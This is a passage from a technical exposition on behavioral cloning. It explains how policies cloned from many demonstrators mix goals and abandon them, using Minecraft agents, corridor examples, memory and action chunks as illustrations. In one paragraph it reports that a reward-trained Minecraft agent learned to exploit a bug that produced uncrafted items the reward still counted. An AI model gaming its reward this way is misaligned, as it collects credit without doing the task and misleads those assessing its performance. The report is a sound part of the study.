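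| The agent comes to | Blind agent | Single-minded agent | Open-minded agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| believe that it has succeeded | may stop | may stop | may stop |
| believe that success is no longer possible | continues | may stop | may stop |
| have a different goal, though success is still possible | continues | continues | may stop |

In their system, an agent can only have goals that it believes it can reach, so the open-minded agent may also stop when success becomes impossible. They suggest that a useful agent might be open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. In this reference, commitment falls between the single-minded and open-minded kinds: an agent keeps a goal until it reaches it, finds that it can't, or learns something that outweighs it. An open-minded agent may stop pursuing a goal simply because it no longer has that goal.

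These definitions refer to beliefs and intentions, which we can't observe directly in a cloned network. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, devised a test that needs only behavior. Fifty students moved a figure across a grid to either of two equally distant restaurants, in as few steps as possible. In the last round, as soon as a player made a move that favored one restaurant, the game pushed the figure back so that the other was closer. Of the 50 players, 35 still went to the restaurant they had first favored. A simulated planner that weighed both restaurants equally did so in none of its 50 runs. When a random push in an earlier round left the restaurants equally far away, people kept to their first choice 30 times out of 41, and the planner did so 26 times out of 52.

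The corridor clone would behave like the planner. After a push from cell 3 back to cell 2, it would go right half of the time, because its next step depends only on the cell. A Markov policy can pass the push test only if the state still records what the policy was doing before the push.

The students' commitment made them take extra steps in a game that rewarded efficiency, so more commitment is not always better. Kinny and Georgeff tested when commitment helps in 1991, using a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent scores by reaching holes that appear and disappear. They compared bold agents, which finish their current plan before reconsidering, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and cautious agents did better when it changed fast.

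Suppose that a reward lies ten steps away and may vanish at any step, and that a new one appears ten steps away whenever the agent arrives or gives up. A bold agent walks all ten steps before checking whether the reward is still there. A cautious agent checks as it walks, which lengthens the walk to eleven steps, but it gives up as soon as the reward vanishes. If the chance of vanishing is 1 percent per step, the bold agent collects about 9.0 rewards per 100 steps and the cautious one 8.6. If the chance is 20 percent, the bold agent collects 1.1 and the cautious one 1.9.

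### Hard cases

Suppose a player who is building a house runs from a monster. If the player returns to the wall once the monster has gone, the escape was an interruption and the goal never changed. Fleeing may even serve that goal, since a dead player can't build. Someone inferring goals from movements alone would still record a switch from building to fleeing. A clone without memory may flee just as sensibly but then fail to return to building. It is now standing in a forest with no wall in view, so it acts like the mixture of everyone who was recorded in that forest, and most of them may have been looking for wood or animals.

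A person can also really change their mind, like a theatergoer who sees a poster for a string quartet and goes to hear that instead. This is a goal switch by definition, but it breaks no commitment if the new information outweighs the old plan. Whether a switch was a mistake depends on what the person had learned before switching, which a recording may not show. The player who abandons a house for no visible reason may have lost interest, or may have just received a message from a friend.

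A clone may also get distracted because it copies an easily distracted person. If a player wanders off after every passing animal and the clone does the same, the clone will be poor at finishing houses even though its imitation is accurate. Better imitation wouldn't help here, but it might if the people in the data were steady and only the clone wandered.

### Switches that nobody made

A clone's switches can therefore come from the people in the data or from mixing their recordings. One way to separate the two is to compare how often the clone and the people switch in the same situations. The situations have to match because a clone that spends more time among distractions will switch more often for that reason alone. People never turn around in the corridor, so mixing created all of the clone's reversals there. Where people do switch, only the clone's excess over their rate is suspect.

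Where the switches happen also helps identify their cause. A clone that copied the distracted player's habit of turning aside when an animal appears will tend to switch at those moments. Mixing produces switches in places where people with different goals all walk straight through, like the middle of the corridor.

A stronger test is to train a second clone on recordings that share one goal. A clone trained only on people heading for the right exit steps right in every cell, so it never reverses. If the second clone still switches, the people in the recordings probably did too. Sorting the recordings by person is not enough, because someone who drives to the station on weekdays and to the hospital on weekends creates the same mixture as two drivers with different destinations.

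Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, ran an experiment of roughly this form, though they measured success and not switches. They trained a simulated robot arm to put a square nut on a peg, using one skilled person's demonstrations, and it succeeded 38.7 percent of the time. Adding more demonstrations from the same person raised success to 54.3 percent, but adding demonstrations from the least compatible of the other people lowered it to 27.3 percent. They then removed the recorded steps that clashed most with the first policy in situations familiar to it, and success rose from 27.3 to 37.3 percent. Everyone had the same goal, but some people reached across the table and then down, while others reached down and then across. They also differed in skill, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of mixing alone.

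Sampling can create switches too. The policy that Wu and colleagues tested starts each new plan from fresh random noise, and different noise can lead to a different route even when the situation has barely changed. This is the same redrawing of goals as in the mixture formula, but it happens once per plan instead of at every step. When they linked each plan's noise to that of the previous plan and trained the policy to use the link, the Mode Switch Rate fell from 3.97 to 3.17 percent and the success rate rose from 73.1 to 79.0 percent. The recorded behavior was the same in both cases, so the switches that disappeared did not come from the people in the recordings.

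## A policy cloned from 70,000 hours of Minecraft video

Minecraft is a game of exploring and building with no set objective. In survival mode, players start with nothing and must gather materials and make tools, but they choose their own projects and can drop them at any time. A policy cloned from many players therefore learns from a wide mixture of goals, few of which the players state in the recordings. In 2022, Baker and colleagues trained such a policy on the web videos that their inverse dynamics model had labeled.

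Searches such as "minecraft survival for beginners" returned about 270,000 hours of video. A classifier kept stretches of at least five seconds that showed survival mode without logos, webcam pictures or other additions, which left about 70,000 hours. These filters selected clips by how the screen looked, not by what the player was doing. A farming tutorial, the first episode of a long series and a hunt for diamonds could all pass, and a clip could begin in the middle of any of them.

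The policy had 0.5 billion parameters, and training it took about nine days on 720 graphics processors. It received 20 small images per second and predicted the keys and mouse movement for each one. It was history-conditioned, but its history covered only 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds.

Early versions of the policy often pressed nothing in more than 95 percent of frames, while people press nothing in 35 percent. Removing idle frames from the training data made the policy craft more. How the policy chose keys also mattered. Suppose half of the players in some situation move forward and attack, and the other half move left and drop an item. A network that chooses each key separately gives each of the four keys probability 1/2, so it produces one of the two recorded combinations only one time in eight, and presses nothing one time in sixteen. Baker and colleagues had the final policy choose most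 keys jointly, so that it could copy whole combinations.

### An hour of play

Baker and colleagues ran the finished policy without a task in newly generated worlds and averaged the results over 2,500 episodes of 60 minutes (72,000 actions) each. The policy chopped down trees, which requires holding the attack button for about three seconds per log, and sometimes made planks and sticks. It also swam, hunted animals, killed zombies, ate berries, made dyes from flowers, took items from village chests, and climbed by stacking blocks under its feet.

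The clone seldom turned its wood into anything useful. The next step toward most tools is a crafting table, which proficient players make in a median of 50 seconds. The clone made 0.19 tables per hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid contractors, and never progressed to tools.

A policy that keeps switching goals would produce a result like this, because it would often leave the wood unused and do something else. But the published results are counts of items, and a low count can have other causes.

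### Narrower recordings

Baker and colleagues then trained the policy further on two smaller datasets. One contained about 3,000 hours from the web videos, made up of the first five minutes of each video whose description suggested a fresh start, such as "new world" or "episode 1". After training on this dataset, the policy made 2.5 times as many crafting tables, 6.1 times as many planks and 4.3 times as many logs as before, but showed no new skills.

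The policy had already trained on the early-game clips, with labels from the same inverse dynamics model, so better labels or more realistic images can't explain the gain. Fine-tuning probably changed the weights p(g|s) in the mixture formula. A player with an empty inventory in a forest may be starting a new world and need wood, or may have just died an hour into a game and be running back to their base. The early-game clips mostly show players of the first kind. Seeing the opening moves again could also have improved the policy's skill at them.

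The other dataset contained about 420 hours in which contractors had ten minutes to build a basic house in a new world. After training on it, the policy made 213 times as many crafting tables as the original clone and 59 times as many planks. It also made its first wooden and stone tools. This is the largest effect of narrowing the data, but the recordings differed from the web videos in more than their goal. They were made with the same game software as the test, their actions were recorded rather than inferred, and the players were contractors with a deadline.

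The multiple also doesn't show whether the policy could finish a house. If the multiple is relative to the 0.19 figure, the policy made about 40 crafting tables per hour, seven times as many as the contractors. A builder rarely needs more than one or two, so the policy had probably learned to repeat the opening steps of house building.

The clone's performance without fine-tuning stopped improving a third of the way through pretraining, but longer pretraining still gave better results after fine-tuning on house-building recordings. The clone was evidently still acquiring skills that it didn't display without training on narrower data.

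### Training with a reward

Training with rewards replaces the mixture of goals with a single objective. Baker and colleagues chose the diamond pickaxe as the objective, which players obtain after making a long sequence of wooden, stone and iron tools. They trained a version of the clone with about 248 million parameters for more than a million ten-minute episodes. The agent received 1/8 of a point for each of its first eight logs, 1 point for a crafting table, 4 for an iron pickaxe and 8 for each diamond pickaxe.

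They also penalized the agent for departing from the pretrained policy. If h is the recent history, π₀ the pretrained policy and π the policy in training, the penalty is

$$\rho \sum_a \pi_0(a\mid h)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(a\mid h)}{\pi(a\mid h)}.$$

The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies agree. It grows when the new policy gives little probability to an action the old one often takes. Suppose the clone is equally likely to chop a tree or walk away. If the new policy chops with probability 0.9, the sum is 0.51, and if it chops with probability 0.99, the sum is 1.61. The weight ρ started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05 percent at each of about 4,000 updates, ending at about 0.03. The agent therefore had to stay close to human behavior at first and could depart from it later.

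| Starting policy | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | No | Almost no reward; never collected logs reliably |
| Full clone | Yes | Reached iron ore and furnaces but never smelted iron |
| Early-game clone | No | Stalled at logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables |
| Early-game clone | Yes | Made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5 percent of episodes |

The best agent also made an iron pickaxe in over 80 percent of episodes and found diamonds in almost 20 percent. Contractors who were trying to make a diamond pickaxe made an iron pickaxe in 57 percent of episodes, found diamonds in 15 percent, and made the diamond pickaxe in 12 percent.

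Without the penalty, the agent ended up making only the four items that the early-game clone could already make. Baker and colleagues think it lost its other skills before it got far enough to earn rewards for them. Some people in the web videos smelted iron and mined for diamonds, and the penalty kept the agent inclined to try the same things, which is a far better way to explore than pressing random keys. A clone's wide range of behavior keeps it from sticking to one project, but that range becomes useful once training rewards some projects over others.

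The advantage of starting from the early-game clone is harder to interpret. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), one of whom also worked on the original project, describe a bug that made an item appear in the inventory without being crafted, which the reward function still counted. The agent that started from the full clone learned to exploit the bug, but the one that started from the early-game clone did not, perhaps because its training had made proper crafting more likely. Dharna and colleagues also say the first agent failed to learn even the steps needed for a pickaxe, whereas the 2022 paper reports that it mined iron ore, which requires a stone pickaxe and could not have come from the bug. The two accounts may describe different runs. Either way, the bug could explain some of the difference that looks like an effect of narrower goals.

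### Other explanations for the missing tables

Baker and colleagues suspected a visual mismatch between the web videos and the test. They compared models with 71 million, 248 million and 500 million parameters. The largest predicted actions in web videos best, but the smallest crafted the most in the game and made a few wooden tools. The smaller models were also better at predicting the contractors' actions, which came from the same software as the test. After training on the house-building recordings, the order reversed and the largest model did best. The larger models may have relied too heavily on details of how web videos look, which a little training on images like those in the test could correct. Goal mixing doesn't readily explain why size matters this way, since all three models learned from the same videos.

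Later work makes the visual explanation more plausible. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, trained a policy on several 3D games and found that it played much worse live than expected from its scores on recordings. They traced the gap to video compression and resizing. Even the difference between two resizing functions whose results looked identical to people contributed to it.

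The contractors were also a poor standard for judging how well the clone imitated the people in the web videos. Many of the videos were aimed at beginners, and people filming tutorials stop to explain things. A player in the tenth episode of a series already has a crafting table. Baker and colleagues asked some contractors to start a new world every 30 minutes, which would raise the contractors' rate of making tables if the average includes those sessions. A fairer comparison would be how often the people in the videos made a table after starting from nothing.

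Short memory could also be a cause, but it can't be the whole explanation. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) studied the reward-trained agent, which also had a memory of 6.4 seconds but behaved very consistently. It went to the nearest tree, chopped four logs and worked through the remaining steps, taking three to ten minutes when it succeeded in making a diamond pickaxe. Jucys and colleagues found that the network gave most weight to the last few frames and to certain earlier ones, such as the frame with the message that appears after a player makes a stone pickaxe. They tentatively suggest that these frames indicate which step comes next.

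An agent with one goal needs little memory because the inventory records its progress, as the log count does in the building game. But the inventory doesn't show whether a player in a web video with a stone pickaxe was about to look for iron, finish a roof or go fishing, and a clone that has no memory of what it was doing seven seconds ago lacks the best remaining clue. Most of the harm from memory loss and goal mixing therefore probably comes from the two combined.

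### Measuring goal switches

Baker and colleagues never measured goal switching, but they could have run an informative experiment by training on the many hours of ordinary play in the contractors' data. These recordings have the same software, recorded actions and pool of players as the house-building ones, but the players weren't all pursuing a single goal. If training on them raised the number of crafting tables almost as much as training on house-building did, the better explanation for the increase would be the visual mismatch or the players' skill. A much smaller increase would point to the narrower range of goals in the house-building recordings.

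One could also run the clone many times from the same saved moment. Jucys and colleagues did this with the reward-trained agent, which mistakes a villager standing under leaves for a tree. They placed one such villager on each side of the agent, at equal distances. In roughly 100 runs, it went left about half the time and right about half the time, and in a few runs it ignored both. For the original clone, the saved moment could be a player in a forest with enough wood for a table. Observers could sort the runs by project and compare how often the clone and the web players leave a project unfinished. A clone that misreads the images would miss trees or misclick in menus whatever its project, and an unskilled one would keep going but take longer. If the problem is that the clone mixes different players' aims, it should carry out each step competently but abandon the project.

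Rare behaviors take many runs to reproduce. In one episode, Jucys and colleagues gave the reward-trained agent enough logs for a crafting table, but it picked them up, dropped them and went off to chop trees. It took more than 500 further episodes to see this again.

To test the role of memory, one could interrupt the clone, for example with an attacking zombie, for three seconds in some runs and thirty in others. If it resumes its project only after short interruptions, it was relying on its memory of what it had been doing.

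A related experiment had the agent copy one demonstrator at a time. Malato, Hautamäki and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset*, used 100 recordings of people looking for caves. Their agent found the recorded moment most similar to its own situation and copied that person's actions until the situations diverged or a time limit passed, then searched again. It found a cave in 40 percent of episodes, compared with 15, 25 and 30 percent for three sizes of the Minecraft clone trained on the same recordings. Everyone in the recordings had the same goal, so the gain might come from following a single route instead of mixing several, or from copying real actions exactly. Repeating the experiment with a new search at every step would help distinguish these explanations.

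### Successors in 2025 and 2026

The 2022 success rates are a poor guide to what AI can do in Minecraft now. In *EviCraft* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro found a diamond in 72 percent of runs in which it had to rely on what it could perceive, and *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports that the agents completed the game. These general-purpose models had a stated objective, and their time limits and controls differed from Baker and colleagues'. Policies cloned from large recordings still have to deal with the players' unstated goals.

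One way to deal with conflicting aims is to avoid situations where they matter. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, trained a policy on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. They read the players' actions from the picture of a controller that some players display on screen. Like the Minecraft clone, the policy did nothing too often until they removed inactive stretches, which left 55 percent of the data. The policy sees one frame and predicts 16 actions at a time, and showing it more frames brought no benefit. Magne and colleagues suggest that this is because the first frame already shows what to do. They had chosen test tasks with that property, so the result may not hold where people's goals diverge. They describe the policy as a fast-reacting system that can't plan over long horizons or follow instructions.

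Yue and colleagues tried to recover the players' goals afterward. They used a commercial vision-language model to label more than 8,300 hours of play with instructions that could have guided the player, such as "move toward the skull gate". They acknowledge that more than one instruction can fit the same behavior. Most frames have no instruction, and the policy plays without any except in tests of instruction-following. According to *Cortex* (2026), it sees the last 200 frames, or ten seconds. Yue and colleagues also gave it its own past actions, and it then held an action for several frames before switching, much as people do. When it got stuck, a person took over and steered it back to a normal situation, and these corrections became training data. They report that it plays well in simple games that don't need complex planning. *GameHorizon Suite* (2026) labels recordings from 21 games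 with instructions on three time scales, from single operations to long-term strategies.

Other projects tell the policy its goal from the start. Baker and colleagues had steered their clone only weakly with video captions, and STEVE-1 later adapted it to follow short instructions. *GTAGym* (2026) describes two more recent agents that learn to play in 3D worlds, SIMA 2 by following instructions and Lumine from images and language. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026), a planner receives a written subgoal and produces video of what should happen next, and another model turns the video into actions. The system learned from Baker and colleagues' recordings of contractors, and before any practice in the game it found diamonds in 5.5 percent of episodes. Dreamer 4, an agent that receives a code for its current task, did so in 0.7 percent. Both systems were told what to pursue, so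 the comparison doesn't show how much difference being told made.

The closest successor outside games is FDM-1, which operates a computer. According to Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, the company labeled 11 million hours of screen recordings with an inverse dynamics model and trained FDM-1 on part of them to predict the next action. FDM-1 can take in nearly two hours of video, compared with about six seconds for the Minecraft clone, so the recording may show what the user has been working on. Training used no existing language model. The company kept transcripts of speech in the data mainly so it could later teach the model to follow instructions.

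Standard Intelligence does not discuss whether FDM-1 wanders or abandons tasks. Its tests measure skills such as typing, memory, hitting targets with the mouse and 3D design, and several of its demonstrations set a narrow task. In one, FDM-1 looks for bugs in a mock banking app by reaching as many different states as possible, which doesn't require sticking to any one user's goal.

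## Memory and action chunks as sources of commitment

A clone that sees its own past has evidence about its goal that a single state lacks, because people's later actions usually fit their earlier ones. In the ideal case, this evidence is enough to remove the problem. Let h_t stand for all the states and actions up to step t. With unlimited data and an exact fit, a clone that receives h_t takes each action as often as people with the same history did:

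$$\pi(a\mid h_t)=\sum_g p(g\mid h_t)\,\pi_g(a\mid s_t).$$

This is the mixture formula with the history in place of the state. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of a whole trajectory τ is the product of the chances of its steps, each given everything before it:

$$P(\tau)=p_0(s_1)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The same product describes the crowd of demonstrators, with the same factors, because the clone starts where they started, acts as they did after each history, and the environment responds to it in the same way. The clone therefore produces every trajectory exactly as often as they did, whereas the memoryless clone matches only how often they visited each state and what they did there. If 5 percent of players abandon a house to build a boat, the clone does so in 5 percent of its runs and adds no extra switches.

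In the short corridor, a clone that starts in cell 1 and sees its full history goes right half the time, while the memoryless clone goes right only a quarter of the time. The clone with memory never turns around after its first step, because no demonstrator with the same history did.

### Inferring the goal from earlier steps

People make mistakes, so one step doesn't show for certain which exit they are heading for. Suppose that people in a long corridor step away from their exit 10 percent of the time, and that a clone starts far from both ends, with even odds between the exits. If its first step goes right, the odds become 9 to 1 in favor of the right exit, and its next step goes right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A second step to the right raises the odds to 81 to 1, while a step to the left makes them even again.

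Each step right multiplies the odds by 9 and each step left divides them by 9, so the odds depend only on the clone's displacement from its starting cell. A clone that can see its position therefore needs to remember only that cell.

The clone's memory contains no goal before it moves. It picks its first step at random, then uses that step as evidence for choosing the next. After one step right and one step left, it is equally likely to go either way, while a person who wanted the right exit would still want it. The clone's overall behavior still matches people's because those who go right and then left are an equal mix of people heading right who slipped on the second step and people heading left who slipped on the first.

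### How a clone with memory loses its goal

**Short memory.** A clone that sees only its last step in this corridor turns around with probability 0.18 at each step, so it walks an average of 5.6 steps between reversals. If it sees its last three steps, it takes about 34 steps on average before most of those three point the other way. People heading for a fixed exit never permanently reverse direction. A short memory also fails whenever people with different goals act alike for longer than the memory lasts. For example, boat builders and house builders both chop logs, and by the time they finish, any earlier clue to their goal is outside the clone's memory.

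How far back the memory reaches can matter more than how many frames it holds. On the twelve ambiguous robot tasks that Lian and colleagues built, a policy that saw only the current frame succeeded 9.0 percent of the time. Adding the last four frames raised this to 10.4 percent, and adding four frames spread over the last sixteen raised it to 28.1 percent. Their model, which summarizes recent frames with a separate network, reached 45.8 percent, but only 31.3 percent on the tasks with several possible goals.

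An exact clone slips as often as people do, so it gives its slips the right weight. An inexact clone slips more often but still weighs each slip as if a person had made it. In the long corridor, people return to their starting cell, where the odds are even, in 20 percent of runs. If a poor fit reversed one in ten of the clone's intended steps, it would return in about 30 percent.

**Hidden facts.** Like the argument for equal averages, the chain-rule argument fails if the recordings omit something that changes what an action leads to. Swamy studied such a case. In each episode, one of five levers is correct. The expert knows which one and usually pulls it, and a signal after each pull indicates whether it was correct. Suppose the expert errs 10 percent of the time and the signal is wrong 10 percent of the time. A clone that starts with a wrong lever grows more confident in it, even though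 the signals are accurate enough to correct the mistake soon. The clone treats its own pulls as an expert's, and experts mostly pull the correct lever, so each pull multiplies the odds of that lever over any other by 0.9/0.025 = 36. A "wrong" signal divides those odds by only 9, so they still grow fourfold. In some settings, Swamy's clones repeated their first choice for 2,000 steps and were right in only one episode out of five.

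This is the same inference that keeps the corridor clone on course. It does no harm there because nobody has chosen an exit for the clone, so its first step can't be toward the wrong one. But if a user wants exit 4 and the clone happens to step left, it becomes steadily more committed to the wrong exit. Swamy's remedy is to train the learner on situations that it reaches itself, for instance by asking the expert what to do there. In simulated running tasks with a hidden target speed, adding five steps of history made ordinary clones worse but caused no such drop in learners that received these corrections.

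### Why longer histories can hurt

Giving a cloned policy more history often lowers its success. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) lists half a dozen earlier studies that found this. The usual explanation is the "copycat" problem, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) diagnosed in several simulated environments. People's actions change slowly, so a network can predict most of them by repeating the last one. Leaving past actions out of the input doesn't prevent this, because the network can usually infer them from past images.

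Suppose a driver holds the accelerator for 49 frames and brakes on the fiftieth, when a pedestrian appears. A network that repeats the last action is right on 98 percent of the frames but fails to brake for the pedestrian. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) uses a similar example, in which the trained network brakes late or not at all, and notes that this failure is not overfitting. Repeating the last action would predict new recordings as well as the training data, so a test on held-out recordings wouldn't reveal the problem.

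A copycat policy can look committed in the corridor, where people also repeat their last step. In the building game, though, it would keep chopping after it had enough wood, because it has learned to continue an action rather than finish a project.

The other difficulty is that there are too many possible histories for demonstrations to cover. Twenty left or right steps in a long corridor can be taken in about a million ways, and careful demonstrators produce very few of them. *BPP* (Mark, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot that had to enter a seven-digit password on buttons whose positions changed in every episode. To press the right button, it had to know how many it had already pressed. This number could be decoded reliably from the network's internal features on experts' recordings, but much less reliably on the robot's own runs. Training the network explicitly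 to predict the number lowered accuracy on the robot's own runs from 86 to 18 percent and the success rate from 55.5 to 19.0 percent.

Mark and colleagues conclude that the training data cover too few histories, and that a better training objective can't fix this. In their method, a vision-language model picks out a few key moments, such as each button press, and the policy receives these instead of the whole history. A robot that fumbles three times before getting sugar into a cup then has the same input as one that succeeds at once. On real robots, this policy's success rate was 70 percent higher than that of the best alternative. The method could also keep the policy on one goal if the key moments included the one where it took a particular branch. But someone has to specify which events count, which is hard when nobody knows the demonstrators' goals.

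Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, report the opposite fault in diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise from a random start. These policies often captured too little of the connection between past and future actions, and training them to predict both tripled their performance. Torne and colleagues also trained the image-processing part of the network on short histories and then froze it. *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) finds that predicting past actions doesn't always help and that the freezing accounts for some of the success, while Mark and colleagues found that freezing did substantial harm. These studies used different tasks and networks, so it is hard to say which is right. No one yet has a reliable way to give policies long memory.

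### Action chunks

An action chunk is a sequence of future actions that a policy predicts together and executes before it chooses again. Chunks give a policy some commitment even without memory, because all the actions in a chunk come from a single draw. If the corridor clone predicts two steps at a time, it reverses in 1 run out of 24, compared with 3 out of 16 for the memoryless clone. If it predicts three, it never reverses, because three steps take it from any starting cell to an exit.

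The benefit of action chunks depends on how long they are relative to the stretch that people with different goals share. In the corridor with 1,000 cells, chunks of ten steps would barely improve on the memoryless clone's 86 percent chance of meeting the deadline. With chunks, the clone would turn around less often, but it could still draw a new direction up to a hundred times.

If a policy chooses independently among M equally likely goals for each chunk, two neighboring chunks pursue different goals with probability 1 − 1/M, or one half for two goals and three quarters for four. *WarmPrior* (2026) describes this switching in a task where half of the demonstrations pass above each obstacle and half pass below. A chunked policy kept to one route within each chunk but still switched between chunks. The proposed remedy, like that of Wu and colleagues, makes the random starting point of each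 plan depend on what came before, and one parameter controls how strongly.

Longer chunks make the policy more consistent but slower to react, since it ignores new observations until the chunk ends. For example, a robot executing a 1.6-second chunk may reach for where a moving cup used to be.

### Bidirectional Decoding

In *Bidirectional Decoding*, Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024) analyze a trade-off in action chunking and propose a way to soften it. They assume that the demonstrator's action depends on the state and on a hidden variable z, such as a subgoal or a preferred hand, which can stay the same for many steps and differ between demonstrations. The policy doesn't observe z, but it predicts the last action in a chunk together with the actions before it, and those actions can carry information about z. The chunk therefore works as a short memory of actions, but the policy doesn't see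 the states it passes through during the chunk.

In a test of the trade-off, the demonstrator moves forward along a line of positions, pauses for several steps in the middle and then continues. When every move succeeded, chunks of ten steps reproduced the pauses exactly. When 20 percent of forward moves failed at random, chunks of five steps worked best, and at 40 percent, choosing a new action at every step worked best.

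Bidirectional Decoding samples a batch of candidate chunks at every step, executes the first action of the best one, and repeats. It doesn't change the trained policy. It scores the candidates on two criteria. The first is backward coherence, which favors candidates that stay close to the previously chosen chunk over the steps where they overlap:

$$L_B=\sum_{\tau=0}^{l-1}\rho^{\tau}\,\big\|a^{(t)}_{t+\tau}-a^{(t-1)}_{t+\tau}\big\|.$$

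Here a^{(t)}_{t+τ} is the action planned at step t for step t + τ, l is the length of the chunk, and ρ is a number below 1 that gives distant steps less weight. The second criterion, forward contrast, favors candidates that resemble other samples from the fully trained policy and differ from samples of an early, poorly trained version. Coherence is meant to keep the policy on its strategy, and forward contrast is meant to keep it from continuing a bad plan for the sake of consistency.

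On seven simulated manipulation tasks, the method improved on drawing a new chunk at every step by an average of 32 percent in relative terms. Combining it with a method that averages overlapping plans raised the gain to 46 percent. In a separate test with a different type of policy, which pushed a T-shaped block into place, Liu and colleagues added random disturbances to the actions:

| Success rate (percent) | No noise | Moderate noise | Strong noise |
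|---|---|---|---|
| Execute whole chunks | 64.0 | 26.9 | 13.0 |
| Draw a new chunk at every step | 48.9 | 38.3 | 29.5 |
| Bidirectional Decoding at every step | 54.4 | 45.3 | 31.7 |

Without noise, executing whole chunks was still better than selecting at every step. The method did better when the policy had to react. Two real robots also had to react, one dropping an object into a cup that a person was holding and the other picking up a cup that someone pulled along on a string. In the second task, the method succeeded at least twice as often as any alternative, though each success rate comes from only 20 trials.

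The method can keep the policy committed to a goal only if the policy still proposes plans that serve it. Suppose the policy reaches a state where each candidate plan has a one in ten chance of serving the old goal. With the default of sixteen candidates, the probability that none serves the old goal is 0.9¹⁶, or about 19 percent, and in that case the policy switches. The method also compares each plan only with the one just before it, so after a switch it does not favor returning to the old goal.

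Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Action Selection for Action Chunking*, object to the amount of computation needed to sample so many candidates. They store the chunks that the policy predicted at recent steps and train a small network to choose among the actions those chunks contain for the current step. The network learns from a reward for completing the task, so someone has to define completion. When goals conflict, that definition would already determine which one to pursue.

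### Do chunks help by keeping policies consistent?

Lazzati and colleagues tested the common belief that action chunks work because they keep a policy consistent. They compared chunked policies with delayed ones on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated robot tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A delayed policy chooses one action at every step, based on an observation from several steps earlier. Because it draws each action separately, it has no mechanism for keeping its actions consistent with one another.

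The table shows success rates on Libero-90 and on a harder task, hanging a tool on a frame, from a benchmark called Robomimic.

| Success rate (percent) | Libero-90 | Tool hanging |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless policy | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Action chunks | 89.2 | 75.2 |
| Fixed delay | 94.0 | 51.6 |
| New random delay at every step | 93.6 | 71.8 |

On Libero-90 the delayed policy did better than chunks, and on tool hanging a random delay came close to chunks. Lazzati and colleagues also tested a version of the chunked policy that kept the order of the chunk but drew each action independently. It reached 93.5 percent on Libero-90 and 75.2 percent on tool hanging, the same as ordinary chunks on the latter task. The link between the actions in a chunk therefore did not improve performance on these tasks.

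Chunks may also help for other reasons. An observation from a few steps ago predicts people's pauses and slow reactions better than the current one. It also comes from a time when the robot had strayed less from the demonstrations. And a policy that learns to predict an action from many different delays behaves like an ensemble, a group of models whose errors partly cancel. Three tasks on a real robot arm gave similar results. Consistency did matter when the robot chose 50 to 60 actions per second, perhaps because people don't change their movements that fast.

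The study provides little evidence about conflicting goals, because its policies didn't face any. On Libero-90, each policy received a code for its current task, and its predictions for a given observation clustered around a single plan. If there is only one plan, separate samples will follow it even if nothing links them. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) suggests that this is common in robot data because observations have so many dimensions, and demonstrations are so few, that a dataset rarely contains two conflicting actions for nearly the same observation. It doesn't settle how often such conflicts occur when one policy learns many tasks.

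In the corridor, a delayed policy would stay on course no better than the memoryless clone, because it would still draw a direction at every step, using its position from a few steps ago. The finding that consistency doesn't matter on Libero-90 is therefore compatible with consistency mattering a great deal when goals are mixed.

### An experiment with conflicting goals

The closest existing test is in *ElevateHead* (Yang, 2026). In its demonstrations, people used a robot arm in a simulated kitchen to complete four subtasks, such as opening a microwave or moving a kettle, in different orders. Yang's policy picks one demonstrated option where the demonstrations diverge and keeps to it for the rest of the episode. It completed all four subtasks in 45.2 percent of episodes, compared with 29.3 percent for a policy that chose again each time it planned. An earlier version, which also chose again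 whenever the arm seemed to stall, completed all four in about 23 percent. Yang attributes most of this difference to those repeated choices, which happened about four times per episode.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, a published diffusion policy, with a different design and much longer training, completed the same kitchen task every time without any such mechanism. Second, the order in which someone does four chores is closer to a style than to a conflicting goal.

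A direct test could reproduce the corridor with a robot arm. Demonstrators would start at random points between two bins at opposite ends of a table and carry a block to the bin chosen by a coin toss. The experimenters would record the tosses but not give them to the policy. One chunked network could then run in three ways: with ordinary chunks, with each action in the chunk drawn independently, and with a delay. The comparison would also include a policy with memory and one using Bidirectional Decoding. The main measures would be how often a run changes direction and how long it takes, since a block in either bin counts as delivered.

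The shared stretch should be several times longer than a chunk in some conditions and shorter than a chunk in others. The experimenters should also vary how often the policy chooses again. In one of Yang's tasks, policies that averaged the demonstrated actions went from never succeeding to always succeeding when they chose every two steps instead of every ten. Sliding the bins during some runs would show how much any extra consistency slows the policy's reactions.

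A policy might also pass such a test by ignoring one of the bins. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports that diffusion policies trained on equal numbers of clockwise and counterclockwise pushes could end up using almost only one direction. This happened in all ten training runs, though the favored direction varied. The experimenters would need to train each policy several times and check that trials starting from the middle of the table end at both bins.

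If ordinary chunks then beat independently drawn ones, and by more when the shared stretch fits inside a chunk, the benefit when goals conflict would come from consistency. If the two performed equally well even when the shared stretch fits inside a chunk, with both bins still in use, the corridor argument would be missing something about how these networks behave.

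## Telling the policy which goal to pursue

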